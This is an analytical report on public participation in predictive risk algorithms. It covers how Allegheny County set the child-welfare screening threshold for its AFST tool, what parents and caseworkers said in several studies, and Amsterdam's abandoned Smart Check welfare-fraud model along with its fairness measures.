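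The Douglas County screen also showed how often children with each score entered foster care within two years. The rate was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. A team could have used these percentages to agree on a cut-off, but Eiermann and colleagues never observed anyone discussing them. The caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, and the tool was new, so their habits may have changed since. But if each team decides for itself how to treat a score of 12, the public has no common cut-off to debate.

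A larger experiment, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), used random assignment to test the effect of showing supervisors a risk score. It covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, over 14 months. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

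### What changed after the county adopted the tool

Allegheny County hired Stanford University researchers to evaluate the AFST twice. The first evaluation compares about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 34,000 reported after it, according to the human services department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The department summarized the second evaluation in *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (September 2023). That evaluation uses reports from October 2019 to March 2021 as its later period.

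| Outcome | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | No overall increase | Up by 2 percentage points, with fewer low-risk and more high-risk children investigated |
| Cases opened for services after an investigation | More investigated children had a case opened or were soon reported again | Down 20%, but also down 18.4% for reports that the law requires the county to investigate |
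| Repeat reports | No fall among children whose reports staff had closed, and a slight rise at ages 4 to 6 | Down overall, but not in the highest-risk group |
| Racial gaps | Smaller in case openings | 92% smaller in case openings; smaller in investigations and removals, but possibly by chance |

The first evaluation also found no evidence that individual staff became more consistent, which was one of the county's aims. However, it measured consistency for only 11 staff members, too few to detect anything but a large change.

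Rittenhouse and colleagues give the strongest evidence in the tool's favour. Their 2026 article found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and White families was 11 percentage points before the AFST and fell by about 3.3 points afterwards. The effect was concentrated among high-risk reports. They also found fewer false positives and false negatives for both groups, using later removals to judge whether each decision had been right.

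The high-risk protocol can label a larger share of Black households and still narrow the gap in investigations, because staff were already investigating Black families more readily. The earlier, 2023 version of the paper suggests that the default raised the investigation rate for high-scoring White families.

It is harder to say how much of this the tool caused, because the county's summary of the first evaluation lists two other changes to how it handled reports that coincided with the launch. Staff had been required to visit any home with a child under 7 before closing a report, and the county lowered that age to 4. It also gave hotline staff a larger role in recommending decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the launch did not coincide with any such changes. The two changes could affect the estimates of racial gaps if they affected Black and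 White families differently.

These studies all compare the county before and after it adopted the tool and its rules together. None tests a high-risk protocol that starts at 16 or 19, so they cannot show that 18 was the right threshold.

### Who chose the line

The developers decided how to present the scores and left the threshold to the county. According to their report, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the county set the threshold to capture as many as possible of the children who had died or nearly died from maltreatment, because these cases were its leaders' greatest priority. Flagging 24% of all reports would have captured 60 of the 123 that involved these children.

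Few of these reports came early enough to prevent the death or injury. The developers therefore treated the cases as a sign that a family was at high risk, and did not argue that an investigation would have saved those children. The aim of capturing these cases could not settle the threshold alone, since the county could have captured all 123 by investigating everyone. Somebody must also have judged how many investigations were too many, but the developers explained the threshold without giving a limit or saying how they weighed missed cases against unnecessary investigations.

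Their figures for the first version of the tool allow a rough estimate of the ratio:

| Label | Share of reports | Removal within two years | Reports without a removal for each one with a removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 24% | 22.3% | 3.5 |
| High | 27% | 8.9% | 10 |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% | 22 |
| Low | 20% | 1.8% | 55 |

If the county had to set one default for each group, it would investigate the mandatory group but not the high group only if it considered a missed removal between 3.5 and 10 times as bad as a needless investigation. This estimate is crude because families near the cutoff differ from the average family in their group.

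It also assumes that every investigation without a removal was needless. From 2016 to 2018, the county opened a case for services after 45% of investigations in the mandatory group. Someone who considers all of those worthwhile would count only about 1.2 needless investigations for each useful one. A parent who experienced the services as surveillance might disagree. People therefore need to decide what counts as a mistake before they can say how many are acceptable.

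County leaders have kept control of the rules since then. The first version had no low-risk protocol until November 2018, when the county added one for homes where every child was at least 12. It covered only 4% of reports. In October 2019 the county extended it to homes where every child was at least 7 and raised its maximum score to 12. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes such changes as "driven by leadership", with input from frontline staff and its own data analysis. It does not mention parents or other residents, and no account of the community meetings before the launch describes anyone asking the audience what the score should be.

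Residents could answer that question without knowing any statistics. Officials could ask them whether the county should investigate eleven more families by default if, on average, a court would remove a child from one of the eleven.

Some American courts separate the score from its consequences more formally. The Public Safety Assessment helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It also flags some defendants as at higher risk of committing a violent offence.

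The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction decides how to act on the scores. A local policy team, which typically includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial staff, draws up a decision matrix, a grid with one score along each side and recommended release conditions in each cell. For a defendant who scores 3 on both scales, one county's team might recommend text message reminders and another's might recommend monthly meetings with an officer. The judge can depart from the recommendation.

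This arrangement gives defence lawyers, who represent the people being scored, a part in setting the rules. The lawyers who represent parents in Allegheny County's family court had no comparable role in setting the AFST's protocols, as far as the published accounts show. But a policy team of court professionals is not the public, and it may not include anyone who has waited in jail for a trial.

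## What families and caseworkers said when researchers asked them

Researchers have asked parents, caseworkers and others who know the child welfare system for their views on some of the choices Allegheny County's leaders made about the AFST. In three studies published between 2019 and 2022, participants said how they thought a model should treat families. But many also doubted that agencies should use their data to score parents, and those who were given the chance suggested other uses for the data.

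### Workshops with a child welfare agency

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency staff and service providers. Toi Āria, a New Zealand design research group, ran the workshops with university researchers in the United States in 2018. Two of the paper's five authors had helped build the AFST.

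The project was a partnership with an agency that was developing a predictive model, according to *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked participants to respond to scenarios about particular design choices but did not ask them whether the agency should have a model.

Brown and colleagues found that distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to people's discomfort with algorithms. They recommended more transparency and better communication. But *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) reports that participants also disliked tools that judge families by their deficits. Clearer explanations would not resolve that objection, because the tools would still score families on what is wrong with them.

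*Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) reports that participants approved of offering young mothers supportive services such as home visits. But they felt it was a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing a child to foster care, and a bigger threat to say 4 in 5. They wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool. An agency could offer the visits without disclosing its model, which would not be transparent, or it could offer them without using a model.

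### Twelve people and three fairness criteria

Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) asked narrower questions in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*. They interviewed four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. In video calls of about 90 minutes, participants examined synthetic cases based on the AFST's data. The researchers did not interview parents who had dealt with Allegheny County's child welfare system, the parents with the most at stake, for ethical reasons.

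The researchers asked whether a fair model should meet each of three criteria for five characteristics, including the child's age and the family's race. For three of the characteristics, the table shows how many of the 12 people said yes. It also shows the share of yes answers across all five.

| Fairness criterion | Child's age | Child's gender | Family's race | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness: the model ignores the characteristic | 2 | 6 | 6 | 41.7% |
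| Statistical parity: the model labels the same share of each group high-risk | 3 | 7 | 6 | 43.3% |
| Equalized odds: false positives and missed cases are equally common in each group | 8 | 8 | 8 | 66.7% |

Equalized odds received the most support, but each person gave the same answer about it for all five characteristics, so the 66.7% represents eight people in favour and four against.

Some participants wanted the model to ignore race because using it could introduce racism, while others wanted the model to use race to correct for past discrimination. Many rejected statistical parity for age because they expected younger children to face more danger. Participants split evenly over statistical parity for race, even though critics of child welfare often cite the over-representation of Black children as evidence of bias.

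Participants understood the questions differently. Some thought the researchers were asking whether equal shares would be enough to make a model fair. Others thought the question was whether a fair model must have equal shares, or whether somebody should force it to. One participant worried that a model under such a rule would be "focused on meeting a number". A person who considered equal shares a good sign but not a necessity could answer yes to the first question and no to the other two. An agency that only counted the answers would not know what people had supported.

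Participants also compared 14 pairs of cases. For each pair, they could give both cases the same label, label only one of them high-risk, or decline to choose. All 12 agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When only the child's age differed, six put the younger child first and five wanted equal treatment. Some comparisons were difficult because the cases differed in several ways or left out important facts. One participant said that receiving public assistance could protect a family or be a sign that it was struggling, depending on why the family needed help.

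### Asking whether to have a model at all

Stapleton and colleagues, working independently of any agency, held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly Black or Latina women in New York or California. Fourteen were parents with personal experience of the child welfare system, and 20 worked for a child welfare agency or had studied child social work. Some belonged to both groups.

Each workshop began with a 10-minute explanation of how predictive models work. Participants then spent an hour discussing what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, the pros and cons of predictive models, and how workers should intervene in families' lives. In the last 20 minutes, each person wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the child welfare system.

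Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. A mother whose child had gone into foster care said parents were already fighting the agency and "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". Caseworkers were often just as critical, and some feared they would be blamed if they disagreed with a score and a child died.

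Participants suggested several other uses for data:

- **Evaluating the agency.** Data could show how well caseworkers, foster homes and services perform. The director of a private agency said that a family with six past cases was one the system had failed to help six times. "It's measuring the system," she said of such data.
- **Preventing unnecessary reports.** A tool could advise teachers and others who must by law report suspected abuse when not to call the hotline, and where else to send a family.
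- **Finding families who need help.** A model could identify families to whom an agency should offer childcare, housing or money.
- **Helping parents defend themselves.** Parents could learn from families who had successfully fought an agency, or check what an agency said about them.

Some participants worried that even a model for offering help would expand surveillance. One director said that "people can't ask for help without a report". Others preferred changes that need no model, such as smaller caseloads, better training and direct payments to families.

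Participants disagreed about what should happen to the child welfare system. In one workshop, the four participants, all child welfare workers, agreed that abolishing it would be best, but two would have kept predictive tools. Several parents who strongly criticized the system wanted to shrink and reform it rather than abolish it. One official thought a model with the right data could reduce caseworkers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

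The sample probably leaned towards critics. The researchers recruited partly through an organization that trains parents as advocates, and they reached only one former foster youth and one adoptee. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the workshops changed people's minds. They write in the main text that opinions did not change significantly, but in an appendix they write that 19 people moved from neutral to disagreeing that predictive tools would improve outcomes. If the appendix is right, much of the opposition formed during the workshops.

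For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months studying a child welfare agency in the Midwest, attending 55 meetings and conducting 20 interviews. They concluded that caseworkers and managers need to trust the outcome a model predicts before they will accept it, and recommended outcomes that build on people's strengths.

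### How the question shapes the answer

Chouldechova was an author of all three studies, yet participants gave very different kinds of answers. One likely reason is that the questions took different forms. If an agency asks a mother whether its model should use her zip code, she can say yes or no, but the agency will have a model either way. If it asks her what it should do with its records, she can tell it to find out which foster homes are unsafe.

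Closed questions give developers answers they can use. If participants in Cheng and colleagues' study put case A ahead of case B, developers could require the model to give A a higher score. They cannot turn a request to help families pay their rent into that kind of requirement. An agency that only wants to improve its hotline score may decide that such a request is off topic, although help with rent could do more for the family than a better score.

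Open questions can influence people too. Stapleton and colleagues asked participants to imagine an ideal system and list changes, which invites criticism of the current one. The three studies also differed in their participants and ties to agencies, so they cannot show how much the wording mattered. A better test would randomly assign people from one group to open or closed questions.

An agency can ask people whether to use a model before asking how it should work, and make clear that "no" is an acceptable answer. Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, said no to Smart Check.

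### What Allegheny County residents knew

A survey of Allegheny County residents shows that the same people can give very different answers depending on how they are asked about algorithms. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,566 responses in April and May 2021. Only 8% of respondents said they knew of an algorithm that the city of Pittsburgh or the county used to help make decisions, and 25% were unsure. But when the survey listed local algorithms, about two thirds recognized at least one. Much of the difference may be due to "smart" traffic lights, which 52% had heard of but many may not have thought of as an algorithm. Fewer (29%) recognized predictive policing, and far fewer recognized any of the other tools, which included child welfare screening.

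The survey also found that 65% of respondents were concerned about a lack of public involvement in creating and maintaining these tools. This figure may be somewhat high because the survey asked people whether they agreed with a statement of the concern, and people tend to agree with statements in surveys. Support for algorithms varied by purpose, with 71% in favour of using them in transportation and 37% in social services.

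Lin and colleagues surveyed volunteers, not a random sample. They emailed 7,982 people on a University of Pittsburgh research registry, and 19.6% completed the survey. About a fifth of the registry had no email address on file, and these people tended to be older, African American and less educated. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and income. Weighting cannot correct for a greater interest in research among volunteers, so awareness across the county may have been even lower than 8%. If so few people know that these tools exist, an open meeting about them will mostly attract people who already follow the subject.

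Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh institute that helped produce the survey, also set up the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms. Its members included experts in law and computer science and representatives of community groups, and it held community sessions in 2020 and 2021. According to Pittwire, the university's news site, the task force recommended involving the public from the earliest planning through any later substantive changes, with more participation for riskier systems. It also called for a public register of algorithms, outside reviews of systems at higher risk of error, and checks on whether a planned purchase includes an algorithm.

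The task force wanted governments to compare each proposed system with the human process it would replace or assist. Stapleton and colleagues' participants were considering other alternatives too. For example, a model may make better decisions than an overworked hotline screener, but hiring more screeners might be better still.

Governments were free to ignore these recommendations. Smart Cities Dive reported at the start that the task force would not seek to make binding suggestions. City and county officials advised the task force but did not sign its final report.

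### Hello Baby and the chance to opt out

Some of what participants wanted resembles Hello Baby, a support programme for families with newborns that Allegheny County launched in September 2020. The county's *Hello Baby* page describes the programme as unaffiliated with child protective services. A predictive model sorts families into three tiers of need. Families can also refer themselves for more intensive services, or a professional can refer them. In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, the developers, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), argue that simpler eligibility rules make prevention costly because they include many low-risk families.

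Unlike families scored by the AFST, parents can opt out of the Hello Baby model. TalkPoverty (2019) reported before the launch that parents would hear about this option at the hospital and again by postcard. Pittsburgh Magazine's *A Helping Hand for New Parents in Allegheny County* says the model uses 59 pieces of data about parents who do not opt out. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, told TalkPoverty that the process was "truly voluntary from start to finish". But an opt-out system counts parents who do not respond as having consented, and parents who have just had a baby may not read a postcard about a predictive model.

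Opting out also gives a family control over only its own score and no say in what the model predicts. In an explanation for parents, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) writes that the model shows how likely a family is to be involved with the child welfare system in the future. A family could need a lot of help and never come to that system's attention. The explanation also mentions a statistical tool, which participants in the 2018 workshops had opposed for offers of home visits.

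Those workshops may have influenced Hello Baby, since they took place two years before it began and Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein worked on both. But the county also commissioned outside ethicists to review the programme, so the opt-out may have come from their review instead.

The later studies have not changed what the AFST predicts, because its latest version predates them. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that working independently let them ask more basic questions but gave agencies no reason to act on the answers.

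More agencies may soon face these choices. StateScoop reported that the federal Administration for Children and Families held a discussion to encourage more states to adopt predictive models. In 2026, the agency published a brief on the opportunities these models offer.

Stapleton and colleagues describe how parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, organized and blocked a tool for assessing which children were at risk of entering the juvenile justice system.

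## How Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients on a screening algorithm

In autumn 2021, Amsterdam presented Smart Check, its algorithm for screening welfare applications, to the Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop the project. The city removed some of the model's inputs but continued. It tried the model on live applications in 2023 and abandoned it that November because it could not rule out discrimination.

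### Why the city wanted a model

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send a suspicious one to the investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the person's home unannounced, which may delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which came from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

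Dutch welfare recipients had reasons to distrust fraud checks. In 1984, a welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a single mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She won in court. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant at home. The city also used the Fraud Scorecard, which treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2019, the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

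Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city was less interested in catching fraudsters than in keeping people out of debt, since recipients have to repay any excess benefits. One city document projected that the model would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

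The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label, the model's target variable, was open to subjective interpretation. The version the city eventually tested used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, another would investigate it and a third would decide on the benefit.

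### The Participation Council's objections

The city created the Participation Council through a 2015 ordinance (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad*). The council had up to 15 members and could advise the city on welfare whether or not officials had asked. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s.

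Open Research Amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) is the city's own account of the consultation. The development team presented in detail the model's purpose, its data and parameters, the analysis of bias, and how the model would change the work of staff. Members asked questions and deliberated before giving formal advice. They could advise against using the model at all, whereas the audiences at Allegheny County's meetings do not appear to have been asked whether to use one. But *Slimme Check* does not mention any discussion of whether "investigation-worthy" was the right thing to predict or where to set the cut-off.

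Two more meetings did not persuade the members. "We distrusted it from the start," van der Vliet told the reporters. In March 2022, the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it.

The model's inputs at that stage included year of birth. One objection from members was that treating age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory. This objection does not depend on whether age is predictive, because a city could find that one age group makes more errors and still decide that nobody should be investigated because of their age.

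Members also thought the model was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city would process the personal data of 1,000 applicants to find about 30 fraudulent applications. The 3% figure is plausible. Lighthouse Reports found that caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, and if more than half of those investigations found nothing, fewer than 3.5% of people had a confirmed problem. Neither number includes fraud that caseworkers missed. The 3% may also include honest mistakes. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, points out that Dutch social security treats every failure to provide required information as fraud.

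The city argued in the Algorithm Register that the model was proportionate. It expected the model to choose whom to investigate better than caseworkers did, so fewer people would be investigated needlessly. The Participation Council compared the amount of fraud with the number of people whose data the model would process, while the city compared the model with its caseworkers. The city had a point, since caseworkers already read every application and would go on making mistakes without a model. But its argument holds only if the model chooses better, and in March 2022 nobody knew whether it would.

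The third objection was that the city was using algorithms on its citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers could not fix this by changing the model.

### What the city accepted and what it set aside

| What the Participation Council said | What the city did |
|---|---|
| Age and other inputs could discriminate | Removed age and other variables, and used fewer inputs overall |
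| Processing everyone's data was disproportionate | Took extra care to show responsible use of data, but still planned to score every application |
| The city's algorithms lacked transparency and democratic control | Listed the model in the Algorithm Register in spring 2023 and informed the city council, without asking for a vote |
| The city should stop | Went on to a live pilot |

The city therefore took advice on how to build the model but not the advice against building it. The changes to the inputs went further than any the public is known to have brought about in the AFST. They also suited the city, which wanted to avoid another scandal and could make them without giving up the project. The Participation Council stopped taking part in the model's development six months after the first presentation. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting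 firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubts that the Participation Council would ever have agreed. "There was too much emotion in that group," he told the reporters, and he thought its members feared another scandal. He may be right that they would have refused any version, since van der Vliet herself says that everyone was against it. But he joined the team only after the council had given its advice. The council's letter also gave a reason that officials could have answered with figures showing how many needless investigations the model would have to prevent to justify processing everyone's data. If refusal was certain from the start, the city was consulting the council only on the details.

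### The city council hears about the pilot

According to the Pulitzer Center, officials told the elected city council about the Smart Check pilot in March 2023, the month they planned to begin it. That was about a year and a half after the first presentation to the Participation Council and a year after its advice to stop.

Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member from the Green Party, complained that she and her colleagues were "being informed" when they should have had a say. She thought any project combining an algorithm with fraud prevention deserved a debate. She later said the city's many protocols had obscured political questions it had never settled, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. Her complaint supports the Participation Council's objection about democratic control. It also shows a weakness in the consultation, because the advice to stop went to the administration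 building the model while the elected members who could have challenged that administration did not know about the project.

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, was informally advising the city on its algorithms. When he saw the plan in February 2023, he thought it had unfixable flaws. In a letter to officials, he warned that even if the city removed bias against migrants as a group, the model could still treat migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, unfairly, and that such bias would be hard to detect. He also doubted that a city could legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens would do next.

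In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. His second argument was similar to what the Participation Council had said about disproportion 20 months earlier.

### What happened in the pilot

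The model screened nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot. Its flags could lead to real investigations, whereas in earlier tests investigators had re-examined old applications without consequences for the applicants.

The published accounts disagree about when the pilot took place and how well the model did.

| Source | Dates in 2023 | Performance compared with caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Open Research Amsterdam | April to August | Appeared better, with fewer false positives |
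| Algorithm Register | April to July | Expected to be better |
| Lighthouse Reports | June to August | More investigations, and hardly any better at finding applications that needed one |
| Pulitzer Center | Planned for March | More applications flagged, and no better at finding the right ones |

Some of the dates may differ because plans changed. The Algorithm Register entry describes the end of the pilot as still to come, so July was probably the planned end date. The same entry gives September 2023 as the end date for the algorithm itself. Lighthouse Reports may have counted from June because the city began using the model on all incoming applications then. Another Lighthouse Reports page, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024, months after the city council had agreed to stop it.

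The disagreement about performance is more serious, because the city's proportionality argument depended on how well the model performed. Lighthouse Reports has stronger evidence than Open Research Amsterdam, which gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports designed its own tests, which the city ran on the confidential records, and published the totals. The Pulitzer Center article doesn't independently support this analysis, because both come from the same investigation. The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' initial screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. But the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model.

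Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were investigation-worthy, far more than among ordinary applicants, so the model may have given too many people high scores. The city could have raised the cut-off to flag fewer people, but that would not have fixed the bias, which had reappeared in the pilot against different groups than in the first tests.

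De Koning and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. But in late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said it would have been "very difficult to justify" continuing with an algorithm that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticize him.

City council members examined the evaluation in early 2024. Two parties, GroenLinks and D66, asked for an extra technical session, which took place in March. On 17 April, the city council agreed with the alderman's decision.

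### Did participation play a crucial role?

The city presents Smart Check as an example of citizen participation, and a page of such examples on Open Research Amsterdam describes the Participation Council's contribution as "valuable input". According to the longer account on the same site, participation played "a crucial role" in the model's development, and the city council's concerns, which reflected those of the Participation Council, ultimately ended the project.

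The first claim has some support. Benefit recipients and advocates identified variables that could discriminate, including age, and the developers removed them. It is less clear whether this advice was crucial, since the team was also trying to avoid other sensitive inputs, like gender and nationality, and might have dropped age anyway.

The order of events suggests that the Participation Council's concerns did not end the project. The city started the pilot about a year after the advice to stop, and the alderman ended the project only after seeing the results. He said this was because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. If the pilot had shown no bias, the city could have continued, even though processing everyone's data would have been just as disproportionate in the Participation Council's view and just as far from democratic control. The council's members may have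 influenced the decision indirectly by making officials more alert to bias, but neither the city's account nor the journalists' gives evidence of this.

There is a case for what the city did. The pilot showed that a model that had looked fair in testing could become biased in use, which nobody could have known in March 2022. The city also kept its promise to test the model and abandoned it when the results were poor. But it learned this by exposing real applicants to mistaken investigations, after the body representing them had asked it not to.

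### Back to the caseworkers

After Smart Check was stopped, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. The city's analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". He argued that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied to the caseworkers too.

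The mayor and aldermen, who form the city's executive, knew about this problem. In October 2023, after the pilot but a month before the alderman ended the project, they wrote to the local audit office that bias in human decisions was at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. In the same letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), they accepted the auditors' recommendations on controlling algorithms. They promised to require the executive's approval for high-risk algorithms and to discuss with the city council how to exclude bias as far as possible. These promises went some way towards the democratic control the Participation Council had wanted, but gave benefit recipients no part in the decision.

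The city has done less about bias among its caseworkers. The 2024 draft letter lists existing safeguards against bias in welfare decisions, including a second person to check each decision and an optional course on working without prejudice. The draft includes a note about possibly adding a reference to the Smart Check analysis. Amsterdam also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

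Van der Vliet was not surprised that the caseworkers were biased, and said her group had always thought so. The city had already measured the caseworkers' mistakes while preparing the model, so it did not need a live pilot to confirm the bias. It could have used those results to improve the caseworkers' work without the model.

The city estimated that Smart Check cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The estimate is rough because existing teams did most of the work. City council members never learned the project's exact cost, and the city produced these figures only when the journalists asked. If the model had saved the projected €2.4 million a year, it would have paid for itself in about three months. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

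Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to focus instead on benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in a recipient's life, and officials' distrust. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied, an idea similar to one from the American child welfare workshops. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

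### The end of the Participation Council

The Participation Council no longer existed by the time the city council agreed to end Smart Check. The executive had proposed abolishing it on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the alderman announced the end of Smart Check, and the city council voted to do so on 24 January 2024. The stated reason in the decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) was an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the dispute played a part. The city would consult organizations that represented recipients until a new system was ready.

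The replacement took a year. On 29 January 2025, the city council created a new advisory board for people covered by the welfare law, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*. The board has 6 to 12 members and advises on the preparation, operation and evaluation of welfare policy, including individual projects. It could therefore advise on a successor to Smart Check, although the ordinance does not mention algorithms.

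When the executive asks for advice, the board has six weeks to respond and can extend this once by up to four weeks. The executive must expressly weigh advice that arrives on time, but it can reject that advice, and the ordinance itself does not require it to explain why. It can ignore advice that arrives late. The Participation Council took several months to reach its view on Smart Check, so a board reviewing another complicated model might struggle to meet the deadline.

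The city also gives the board more support than before. City staff must explain policy questions to the members and write up their advice as they wish. This could help people with no experience drafting policy documents, but it makes the board depend on the administration it is supposed to criticize. The executive appoints the members and the independent chair.

Former members of the Participation Council cannot join the new board. According to the ordinance, this is part of a term limit meant to give other people a turn. The rule excludes van der Vliet and anyone else who took part in the Smart Check consultation as a council member, although the new board can still ask for their views.

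Members initially had to be recipients or representatives of recipients' organizations. Later in 2025, an amendment (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) opened membership to anyone the executive judges to have relevant experience, expertise or ties to recipients.

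## Choosing a definition of fairness for Amsterdam's algorithm

Before Amsterdam could test Smart Check for bias, it had to decide what would count as bias. The city wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, but there are many ways to measure this. The first version was unfair to applicants without Dutch nationality on three common measures and unfair to Dutch applicants on a fourth. City officials chose which measure to use, and there is no record that they asked welfare recipients.

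### How Smart Check scored an application

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what raised an applicant's score. It used 15 inputs and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

The model learned to predict the subjective label "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports points out that caseworkers may have wrongly applied the label to non-Dutch people more often than to Dutch people.

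### Four measures of the same flags

Lighthouse Reports published results for the city's original model. Converted to counts per 1,000 applicants in each group, they look like this:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and needed investigating | 209 | 353 |
| Flagged, but did not need it (false positives) | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but needed investigating | 261 | 244 |
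| Not flagged, and did not need it | 393 | 226 |

Each of four fairness criteria requires a different percentage to be equal for both groups.

| Percentage | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (statistical parity) | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | False positives ÷ everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
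| False positive share | False positives ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ applicants who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The last three rows divide the same number of wrongly flagged people by different totals. For Dutch applicants, the 137 false positives are 39.60% of the 346 people flagged, 13.70% of all 1,000 applicants and 25.86% of the 530 who did not need investigating. An investigator would care about the first figure, because it is the chance that investigating a flagged applicant is a waste of time. An applicant whose papers are in order would care about the last, because it is their chance of being flagged anyway.

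Lighthouse Reports does not say which data set the figures come from. The non-Dutch false positive share is 1.29 times the Dutch one, which is consistent with the 30% gap the city found when it ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. But the figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. Those rates are closer to the training data, in which more than half the cases needed investigating, than to ordinary applications, of which caseworkers flagged about 7%.

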